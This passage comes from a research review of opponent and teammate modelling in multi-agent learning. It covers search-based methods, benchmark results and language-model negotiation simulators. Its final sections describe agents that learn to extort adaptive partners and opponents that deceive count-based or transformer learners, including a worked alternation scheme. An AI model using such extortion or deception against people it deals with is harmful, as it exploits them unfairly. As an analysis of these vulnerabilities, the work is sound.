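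| Action | Partner joins in (twice) | Partner leaves (once) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the large item | 0.5 + 0.098 = 0.598 | 0.098 | 0.431 |
| Walk to the small item | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.098 = 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

Collecting the large item has the highest value in the search, and with a threshold of 0.35 the agent would collect it. If the partner had joined in only once, collecting would average 0.265 and walking would be better at 0.308. Both values are below the threshold, so the agent would follow the actor instead.

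Collecting is better whenever the partner joins in with probability above 0.42, so the planner doesn't need an exact prediction. But three simulations give a noisy estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the partner joins in during at most one of the three simulations, and the search then ranks the worse action higher.

The experiments used three simulations for each action, L = 3 and γ = 0.7. With six legal actions, the search runs 72 simulated steps before every real one. It multiplies the critic's estimate by 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Jing and colleagues trained the critic without discounting, so the search favours early rewards more than the training did.

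### What the search added

Jing and colleagues tested OMIS in predator-prey, level-based foraging and Overcooked. They trained a varied population of 20 opponent policies for each environment and kept 10 of them out of OMIS's training. Each test used five random seeds and lasted 1,200 episodes, with a new opponent every 20 episodes. The ratio of seen to unseen opponents was 10:0, 10:5, 10:10, 5:10 or 0:10.

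OMIS had higher average returns and lower variance than the other methods, including LIAM, DRON and MBOM, in all three environments. Even without search, in most cases it beat the existing methods that do not update their networks during play. All the methods used the same kind of transformer, but they did not all have the same information about the opponent, so the most useful comparisons are between different ways of searching with the same actor.

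OMIS's search consistently improved on using the same actor without search. In Overcooked, the average returns with and without it all lay between 140 and 180 points, so the gain was at most two soups an episode. Another search method, SP-MCTS, used a fixed, hand-written opponent model. It helped less and sometimes made the actor worse, particularly in Overcooked. Jing and colleagues suggest this may be because its opponent model could not adapt and because Monte Carlo tree search has to balance trying new moves against repeating promising ones, which is hard to tune. *BRExIt* (2022), which describes a tree search method that uses learned opponent models, cites earlier evidence that opponent models improve search when they are exact or partly correct.

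The imitator's predictions were far from exact. The table shows how often it predicted the opponent's action correctly.

| Environment | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 60.4% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| Level-based foraging | 63.1% | 56.3% | 59.2% |
| Overcooked | 79.8% | 64.4% | 71.9% |

At 46.4% accuracy, the chance of predicting four moves in a row correctly is about 5%, if the errors are independent. Jing and colleagues conclude that OMIS does not depend on very precise estimates. This is plausible, since a wrong prediction often leaves the agent's best action unchanged. Accuracy may also understate the imitator's quality. If an opponent goes left with probability 0.55, even a perfect model can predict its action only 55% of the time, but it would still give the planner exactly the right probabilities.

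Jing and colleagues also prove that the search cannot lower the expected return, but only against the seen policy that OMIS attributes to the opponent. An agent that mistakes C for B would search with B's probabilities and confirm its decision to go left. The proof also assumes an exact critic and the best available moves later in the simulation, and it does not cover the threshold.

The threshold's effect is hard to explain. It was 10 in predator-prey and 0 in foraging and Overcooked. According to the formula, a threshold of 0 rejects the search's choice only if its estimated value is exactly zero, which should almost never happen. Yet removing the threshold notably reduced performance in both foraging and Overcooked.

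OMIS is not designed for games with hidden information, where its search would usually also need a belief about the true state, which adds a lot of computation. The main version simulates each step with the game's true rules, but Jing and colleagues also tested a variant that learns the rules from the training data. This variant performed somewhat worse than the main version but better than OMIS without search, and it generally beat the other methods.

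### Feeding a prediction back into the transformer

In *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) use an explicit prediction without search. Their transformer first predicts the opponent's current action from the agent's past observations, actions and returns-to-go, then adds the prediction to its input as a token and chooses the agent's own action. Training on recorded games penalises errors in both outputs. The name comes from self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that match what it observes.

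The transformer computes the extra token from the same history, so the token adds no new evidence, but it gives the network an intermediate result on which to base its choice. To test whether this helps, Li, Xie and colleagues used the same losses to train a second version, which predicts the opponent's action but doesn't feed the prediction back. Both versions controlled three predators chasing a prey. The scores below come from training on expert games.

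| Prey's policy | Score with feedback | Score without feedback | Accuracy with feedback | Accuracy without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the recordings | 126.2 | 122.9 | 100% | 100% |
| From another training algorithm | 11.9 | 7.5 | 69% | 61% |
| Standing still | 54.9 | 32.5 | 98% | 91% |
| Random | 39.0 | 38.3 | 31% | 29% |

Li, Xie and colleagues consider the two versions similarly accurate and attribute the higher scores to the feedback. Accuracy also rose in some cases, so better predictions may explain part of the improvement in scores. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 10% of the prey's action, which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. If the random prey draws both numbers uniformly, no prediction should be correct more than about 2% of the time, so the reported 31% probably measures something easier.

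In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the method predicted the opponent's moves with 97.8% accuracy against strategies from its training data and 90.9% against ten unseen strategies, though accuracy against one unseen strategy was only 56%. It earned the highest total reward in both tests. Against Pavlov, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice, the transformer cooperated for a few rounds and then tried defecting. Pavlov defected in reply, and the transformer returned to cooperation.

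### Language models as opponent simulators

Opponents in a negotiation rarely repeat a message word for word, so an agent cannot simply count their past actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, adapt fictitious play to this setting. They give a language model the transcripts of earlier negotiations, ask it to summarise the opponent's habits, and have it play the opponent's part. Before each turn, the agent drafts five replies based on different strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each, and sends the reply with the best simulated result. The language model's weights stay fixed.

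When the opponent's response is uncertain, the simulator is instructed to favour outcomes that benefit the agent. This encourages the agent to try promising offers with unknown results, but it also makes the simulated opponent less realistic by design.

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by planning against an inaccurate simulator of its opponent. The simulator's error at each of the opponent's turns is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real opponent assign to any set of replies. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate of a policy's value is wrong by at most the sum of these errors. The paper gives the same sum as the limit on lost reward, but the correct limit is twice as large. Suppose an agent earns 1 for choosing the same side as its partner, who goes left with probability 0.55, and the simulator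 puts that probability at 0.49. The agent then goes right and earns 0.45 on average instead of 0.55, so it loses 0.10, which is more than the simulator's error of 0.06.

The experiments used two games. In one, a buyer with a secret budget of 63 bargains with a seller whose secret cost is 43. In the other, two agents trade resources they value differently. The table shows how much three language models improved over their ordinary play against an opponent that also remembered past negotiations. It compares full simulation with a version in which a language model rates the candidate replies without simulating what follows.

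| Model | Method | Buyer | Seller | Trading, moves first | Trading, moves second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulation | +3.02 | +2.80 | +30.65 | +1.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rating only | +0.68 | +2.06 | +20.69 | +1.56 |
| Qwen3 | Simulation | +10.04 | +18.54 | +8.95 | +29.65 |
| Qwen3 | Rating only | +4.06 | +18.10 | −0.05 | +24.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulation | +4.80 | +14.74 | +13.27 | +6.08 |
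| Llama 3.3 | Rating only | −1.82 | +10.64 | −3.84 | +9.55 |

Simulation did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though several differences were small relative to the variation over ten runs. The exception was Llama moving second in the trading game, where simulation improved results the least of the four methods tested. Simulating everything in a single long chain of thought usually worked worse than using a separate opponent model.

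Even with their past games in context, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that negotiated 20 times got mostly the same results in the last five games as in the first five. The separate simulator did improve as the history grew, more often picking the reply that would have done best in a test against the real opponent.

The simulator and the opponent were both language models, and they may behave similarly in ways that make prediction easier. When the agent and its opponent were both Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues tried to limit this by using the smaller Flash-Lite as the simulator. The two models still belong to the same family, and a human negotiator could be harder to imitate from a few transcripts.

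## Performance with unfamiliar, learning and deceptive agents

An agent can play well with a new partner without inferring much about it. It may treat the partner as the most similar one from training, as the closest-policy theorem for OMIS predicts, or it may play in a way that suits most partners. TAO did well against unseen opponents, but those opponents resembled the ones it had trained with. OMIS predicted the actions of unseen Overcooked partners less accurately than those of seen partners. A harder test uses partners from a different source, so that the training data contain no close match.

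### Learned teammates in training, hand-written ones in the test

ICRL4AHT, a 2026 benchmark by Jing and colleagues, tests in-context reinforcement learning for ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with strangers without agreeing on anything beforehand. The agents train on records of play with learned teammates in OvercookedV2. The agents' weights are then fixed, and they play 100 episodes with each hand-written teammate.

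The records come from ordinary reinforcement learning. For each training teammate, the researchers trained a PPO agent from scratch in 1,024 simultaneous copies of the kitchen. They ran each copy for 146 episodes and saved the first 100 steps of each episode. The two main methods use these records differently.

Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a transformer to predict the PPO agent's next action from the recent history hₜ, which can span several episodes:

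L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The PPO agent improves over the course of the record, so with a new teammate the transformer should also keep performing better than it did in its own recent episodes.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict what the PPO agent would do at the end of its training. Its input is the current observation o and a set D of past transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation:

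L = −log π(a* | o, D)

where a* is the fully trained agent's action. Suppose a teammate never fetches dishes, and finished soups stay in the pot. AD should reproduce the gradual discovery that the agent has to fetch them itself. DPT should recognise the situation from the transitions and fetch a dish at once. AD adds to its context at every step and DPT only at the end of each episode, so DPT has no history of its teammate during the first one.

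For each layout, Jing and colleagues used 80 training teammates produced by four algorithms, all designed to create variety. The simplest, Fictitious Co-Play, trains policies from different random starting points and saves snapshots at several stages of training. Best Response Diversity (BRDiv) gives each teammate its own partner and rewards it for failing with everyone else's:

score = 2 × (return with own partner) − 0.5 × (sum of returns with the others' partners)

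In a population of ten, a teammate that earns 40 points with its own partner and 10 with each of the other nine scores 80 − 45 = 35, while one that earns 40 with every partner scores 80 − 180 = −100. The algorithm therefore favours teammates that need different responses, so telling them apart should be useful. A variant of BRDiv replaces the weighted sum with constraints. The fourth algorithm, CoMeDi, adds teammates one at a time and trains each to be incompatible with the existing teammate it would otherwise work best with.

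A filter then removed teammates with an average return of 20 or less. A second filter kept only 128 of each teammate's 1,024 records, choosing those that combined high final returns with large improvement. This cut the data from about 1.2 billion steps to 150 million.

The test teammates belong to four hand-written families with five variants each. Recipe-aware teammates look up the current recipe and follow it, but contribute little on their own. Territory teammates stay in one part of the kitchen, and some variants block passages, hoard items or hardly move. Assembly-line teammates specialise in part of the work, such as fetching ingredients or serving. Utility-greedy teammates score eight possible jobs at every step and do the one with the highest score. Learned and hand-written teammates typically choose different actions in more than half of the situations tested. The filter on training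 teammates adds to this difference, because the agents have no records of play with any teammate as unhelpful as the laziest test teammates.

### The results and what the averages hide

The table shows mean returns over all the teammates and layouts in each test. AMAGO is another transformer method, here trained on the same records to maximise return instead of copying actions. The last column is for an agent that acts at random. (Some averages in the paper's text do not match its tables, which are the source of the figures here.)

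| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar layouts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new layouts | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Returns also stayed flat over the 100 episodes. Jing and colleagues conclude that the transformers fail to infer their teammates' policies from the history and instead play a fixed, average strategy.

The comparison with random play is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The next table splits the familiar-layout results by teammate family.

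| Layout | Method | Recipe-aware | Territory | Assembly line | Utility-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four layouts | AD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 40.0 |
| | DPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 40.0 |
| | Random | −1.5 | −1.6 | 9.0 | 38.2 |
| Test wide | AD | −18.0 | −3.6 | −3.5 | −6.3 |
| | DPT | −23.4 | −11.1 | −19.8 | −9.3 |
| | Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Demo wide | AD | −3.2 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
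| | DPT | 1.0 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| | Random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In four of the six layouts, the return depends almost entirely on the teammate. The utility-greedy cook delivers about two soups whatever its partner does, and neither player scores when the teammate is a recipe-aware or territory cook. AD and DPT differ by at most 0.2 points in each of the 16 combinations of these layouts and the cook families. These layouts make up two thirds of the average but provide almost no information about what each method inferred.

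The random agent ties with DPT because of the test wide layout. Without this layout, the averages are 11.3 for AD, 12.0 for DPT and 8.9 for random play. Agents lose 20 points for serving a wrong dish. The random agent scores zero on test wide, presumably because it never serves a dish, while DPT scores −23.4, equivalent to more than one wrong dish per episode. DPT has therefore learned to cook and serve, but not to serve the right dish. This may have little to do with the teammate, since the agent sees only two squares in each direction and may have lost track of the recipe.

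Results in new layouts are even harder to interpret as a test of partner inference. One test swaps the pot and the serving area in a cramped kitchen. Paired with the utility-greedy cook in this layout, the random agent earns 17.9 points, while AD earns 3.3 and DPT earns 2.3. The trained agents apparently get in the way of a teammate that could score without them, probably because they are following routes learned in the old kitchen.

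The benchmark also doesn't include the best possible return with each hand-written teammate. The PPO agents averaged about 40 points at the end of training, but with learned teammates. If a territory cook blocks the only passage, even the best response may earn nothing, in which case an agent that always scores zero is doing as well as it can. To measure the value of inference, researchers would need to know, for each teammate, the return of the best response and the return of the best single policy that ignores the history. The difference between them is the most that inference can add.

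The best evidence for Jing and colleagues' conclusion comes from an experiment with learned teammates that were held out of training. These teammates come from the same source as the training ones, so they lack the most extreme behaviour in the hand-written set. AD and DPT did moderately better with them, but their returns still hardly rose from one episode to the next. Flat returns don't rule out that AD recognises a teammate within the first episode, but they are more informative about DPT, which should improve in the second episode if it can use information from the first.

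Jing and colleagues also report a small difference between the average return of the last 20 episodes and that of the first 20. This measure could miss fast adaptation. The standard context holds 500 steps, or five episodes, so an agent might finish adapting after five episodes. If its return then jumped from 0 to 20, the measured difference would be only 5. However, the episode-by-episode curves show no such jump.

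### Attempts to repair the methods

The researchers tested several possible explanations for the failure. The table shows average returns when teammates' actions are added as an input, and when a GRU, a type of recurrent network, replaces the transformer in AD.

| Method | Test wide | Demo wide | Cramped kitchen, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | −7.9 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AD with teammates' actions | −3.6 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
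| AD with a GRU | −6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| DPT | −15.9 | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| DPT with teammates' actions | −11.8 | 9.4 | 1.4 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between teammates. Showing the agent what its teammate did reduced the losses in test wide but did not make returns rise over time, so hidden actions are not the main obstacle. The GRU's similar results suggest that attention isn't the cause either. Larger transformers, with up to 12 layers instead of four and trained for five times as many steps, performed modestly better, but their return curves were just as flat.

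Longer contexts helped in some cases. In test wide, DPT's average loss fell from 15.9 points with 500 steps of context to 8.7 with 2,000, while AD's barely changed. Even contexts of up to 10,000 steps did not produce good results in the hardest settings.

The training records may be part of the problem for AD. If returns rise steadily from 0 to 40 over 146 episodes, they improve by only about 1.4 points in five episodes, less than a tenth of a soup. They would improve by about 27 points over a context of 10,000 steps, so if slow improvement were the whole explanation, the longer contexts should have helped more. The PPO agent also learned from all 1,024 kitchens at once, while each record covers only one of them, so most of the experience that caused the improvement is missing from the transformer's context, however long it is.

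None of the methods was trained to predict the teammate. The added action input gives the network information but does not reward it for using that information. Jing and colleagues tried an extra loss for predicting the agent's own next observation, which gave slightly steadier results with familiar layouts. LIAM's experiments suggest that such a loss would help little, because predicting only the controlled agent's own data worked badly there. The benchmark therefore shows that AD, DPT and AMAGO do not adapt to partners over several episodes when trained on these records. It does not test an encoder like TransAM's, and Jing and colleagues propose losses for predicting partner behaviour as a next step.

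### Training with a broader population

If encoders mainly recognise familiar policies, a more varied training population should help, because a new opponent is more likely to resemble a known one. Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* by training the same methods with different sets of 30 opponents. Their framework, OEOM, generates opponents that vary in strength and style.

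Strength comes from population-based training. Six policies play one another and learn from the results, and after each round a copy of the strongest opponent replaces the weakest. Style comes from a bonus for being recognisable. A separate network q estimates which policy k produced the opponent's history hₜ, and at each step policy k receives

log q(k | hₜ) − log q(k | hₜ₋₁)

If the estimate for the correct policy rises from 1/6 to 1/2 during an episode, the bonuses add up to log 3, or about 1.10. Policies therefore receive larger bonuses when their behaviour distinguishes them from the others. After 25 rounds there are 150 policies. The program ranks them by how well they do against their best responses and picks 30 at equal intervals, so the training set ranges from weak to strong.

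The comparison sets contained 30 hand-written scripts or 30 policies trained by self-play. Jing and colleagues tested the resulting agents in predator-prey, level-based foraging and Overcooked, with opponents of three strengths that switched every ten episodes. OEOM generally gave the best results against unseen opponents, most clearly in predator-prey and Overcooked. Removing either the strength or the style objective generally worsened results. Results also tended to improve with larger OEOM populations, up to 42 opponents.

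One baseline agent copied the best responses in the training data without any information about its current opponent. LIAM, DRON and MeLIBA outperformed it during training but often did worse than it against unseen opponents. This is some of the clearest evidence that an opponent model can learn to recognise its training opponents and then give the policy wrong information about new ones. The framework's own transformer, IOM, beat the baseline both during training and against unseen opponents, and it improved steadily as the population grew.

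IOM also receives more information than LIAM. Its context includes the opponent's observations and actions from the previous episode and the opponent's actions so far in the current one. The comparison between training populations is more reliable than the comparison between methods, because it changes only the opponents. It shows that diversity in training improves results against unfamiliar opponents, but it does not show whether the agent infers new policies or has more known policies to match them with. Like a contrastive loss, the style bonus also rewards recognisable habits that do not affect the best response.

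### Teams of varying size and new tasks

In all these experiments the researchers control a single agent. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which the researchers control only some of the agents and the rest are unfamiliar. The number of controlled agents varies between episodes. The paper's method, MAT-NAHT, adds a history to Wen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Transformer. The encoder reads all the controlled agents' observations and actions from the last k steps, and training uses only the reward.

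The test was a StarCraft battle of three units against five, in which the program controlled one or two of the three. MAT-NAHT earned higher returns than POAM, an earlier method with a separate loss for modelling teammates, even when POAM's value estimates used the observations of all the controlled agents. It also needed less than half as much training to converge. Without its history, MAT-NAHT learned only about as efficiently as POAM.

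Wang and colleagues suggest that the history helps the transformer distinguish types of teammate. It may also help the agents remember enemies that have moved out of sight, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. The test teammates were new, but they came from the same five algorithms as the training teammates. The result shows that a transformer trained on reward alone can outperform a method with an explicit modelling loss, at least when the transformer controls several units and can coordinate them directly.

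In *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that returns can rise over several episodes while the transformer's weights stay fixed. A whole team faces a new task in level-based foraging or StarCraft, such as a battle with a different mix of units. Each agent searches a memory for past trajectories that resemble its current situation and adds them to its transformer's context. At first, the memory holds mostly trajectories from training tasks. Episodes from the new task gradually replace them, and the search favours those with high returns.

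The agents can do this from their local trajectories because each agent's encoder learns, from that agent's data alone, to produce vectors similar to those of a central encoder. The central encoder is trained first, on the whole team's data, to predict actions, rewards and next observations. In the most varied StarCraft test, the full method reached an average return of 14.5 after adaptation. The average was 10.6 when the central encoder learned only to predict actions, 11.2 when the memory contained only old records, and 12.2 when it contained only new ones.

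These results make it less likely that in-context learning is generally unsuited to teams, and suggest that choosing relevant episodes can be better than using the most recent ones. But Jiang and colleagues test adaptation to an unfamiliar task, and the partners are familiar because all the agents in a team share one trained model. ICRL4AHT's first test uses unfamiliar partners in familiar kitchens.

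### Pokémon against human players

People are more varied than any of these artificial partners. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on records of about 475,000 human battles. In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of creatures and chooses every turn whether to attack or swap the active creature for another. In the four older versions used here, each creature on the opponent's team stays hidden until it appears in battle.

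The transformer, with up to 200 million weights, reads the current battle from its beginning. Each observation describes only the opponent's active Pokémon, so the network must use the history to remember the others and guess what is still hidden. For example, if two Pokémon often appear on the same team, seeing one makes the other more likely. The network has no separate loss for predicting the opponent. The best model, SynRL-V2, copies only the recorded actions that a critic rates above the policy's average. This filter is useful because the records include players of every level.

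In anonymous online games, the best models had an estimated 64% to 80% chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on the version of the game, and ranked in the top 10% of active players. They did not simulate future moves. The models are built on AMAGO, and an offline version of AMAGO failed to adapt in ICRL4AHT. Given the models' success here, that failure probably has more to do with the data and the task than with the basic approach.

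High rankings do not show how much the models infer about individual players. Much of the hidden information is about the opponent's team, and a good estimate of the team may be enough to choose strong moves without knowing the player's habits. The models also keep no memory between battles, so they cannot learn about a player over several games. Recognising familiar patterns would help least against rare teams or uncommon strategies. Grigsby and colleagues report that in long battles the models sometimes began to make nonsensical decisions, particularly against these teams and strategies.

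One of their experiments shows how this kind of recognition can go wrong. They had a model called SynRL-V1 play recent versions of itself with realistic teams, added the games to its data and continued training. The new model became much better at beating SynRL-V1, but its results against people were inconsistent. Replays showed that it was playing as if the human opponent were SynRL-V1. A battle against a person began much like one of the self-play games, so the history contained little evidence of a different kind of player.

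The researchers then returned to SynRL-V1 and used self-play games with deliberately unusual teams. Real battles looked different from these games from the start, so the model could learn general tactics from self-play without expecting human players to behave like an earlier version of itself. Training with more partners is therefore not always better, because it also matters whether the agent can tell from the history which group a new partner belongs to.

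### Partners that learn

All the partners in ICRL4AHT and OEOM follow fixed policies, but a partner that learns can exploit the way an agent adapts to it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents played half their games against fixed strategies and half against another learning agent, without being told which kind they faced. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

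One of their two training methods uses a sequence model that predicts actions, observations and rewards. To improve its policy, the program simulates the rest of the game after each possible action and estimates the action's value Q. It then changes the model's probabilities p according to

π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(βQ(h, a))

and trains the model on the resulting games. If cooperation and defection start at 50% each, cooperation is worth one point more and β = 1, the probability of cooperating rises to 73%.

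Agents trained with this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only with another learning agent, they learned to defect. They also learned to defect when they were told at the start whom they faced, including the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy. The agents therefore seem to learn to cooperate only when they have to infer whom they face from the history.

Weis and colleagues explain this in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and move towards the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion, making cooperation just attractive enough that the other player accepts an unfair deal.

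In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 5. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other player has cooperated and always defects after a defection. A player that always defects loses 3 points a round, while one that always cooperates loses 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 on average, so cooperating is the better response. Against a player that always cooperates, the extorter loses an average of only 0.6, less than the 1 point it would lose under mutual cooperation.

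The frozen agent is vulnerable to extortion because it adapts well. An agent that always defected could not be extorted, because nothing the extorter did would change its behaviour. When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Telling the agents whom they face probably prevents this cooperation, because they can then adapt to fixed strategies and defect against learners.

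This is much better evidence of in-context adaptation than the kitchen experiments, but the task is far easier. Both players see every move, there are only two actions, and five numbers completely describe each fixed strategy. Training also samples the whole range of those numbers, so no fixed strategy of this type is truly unfamiliar.

### Partners that mislead

An opponent that knows how an agent makes predictions can try to deceive it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents of simple learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has chosen each action. One such learner, fictitious play, always picks the action that would have earned the most against all of the other player's past moves.

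They count a player as honest if it announces a fixed set of action probabilities and sticks to them. The deception bonus over T rounds is

bonus = (highest total payoff from any sequence of actions) − T × (average payoff of the best honest strategy)

In one example, a predictor guesses whether a deceiver will go left or right, and the winner takes a point from the loser. The predictor can also sit out for a tiny reward. An honest player can do no better than choose each side half the time, which earns nothing. A deceiver can do better by alternating, starting with right. When the counts of right and left are equal, the predictor sits out and the deceiver goes right. Right is then ahead, so the predictor guesses right, and the deceiver goes left and wins a point. The counts are equal again and the cycle repeats, so the deceiver earns a point every second round.

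The predictor's estimate that the deceiver goes left half the time is accurate in the long run, but the predictor loses because it ignores the order of the moves. A transformer that reads the sequence could detect simple alternation, which counting misses. But an opponent could still fool the transformer by exploiting the way it uses its context.

In the left-or-right game, an agent that relies on TAO's five-episode window usually responds to whichever style produced most of those episodes. Suppose an opponent plays like A for three episodes, then like B for three, and keeps alternating. Before each episode, three of the previous five will have come from the style the opponent is not about to use. The agent would almost always choose the wrong response and succeed about 30% of the time, compared with 60% if it ignored the history and always went right.

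Ahmadi and colleagues show that an opponent's gain from deception can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others, such as those where the learner has one action that is always best. Finding even an approximately optimal deception against fictitious play is computationally hard in general. This difficulty gives learners little protection in practice, because a deceiver can compute an optimal plan when the game or the learner's memory is small, and in some games a crude plan is profitable. Ahmadi and colleagues also give an algorithm for learning to deceive a count-based learner whose exact rule is unknown.

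Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies learning rules against which no opponent can earn more than the best honest strategy would. Other work limits the probability of any single action, so that a deceiver can never be sure how its victim will respond. Transformers trained to copy best responses to fixed policies, such as TAO and OMIS, have no such guarantee. Their training includes no opponents that build up a pattern in order to break it, so they do not learn to discount a history that looks convincing.
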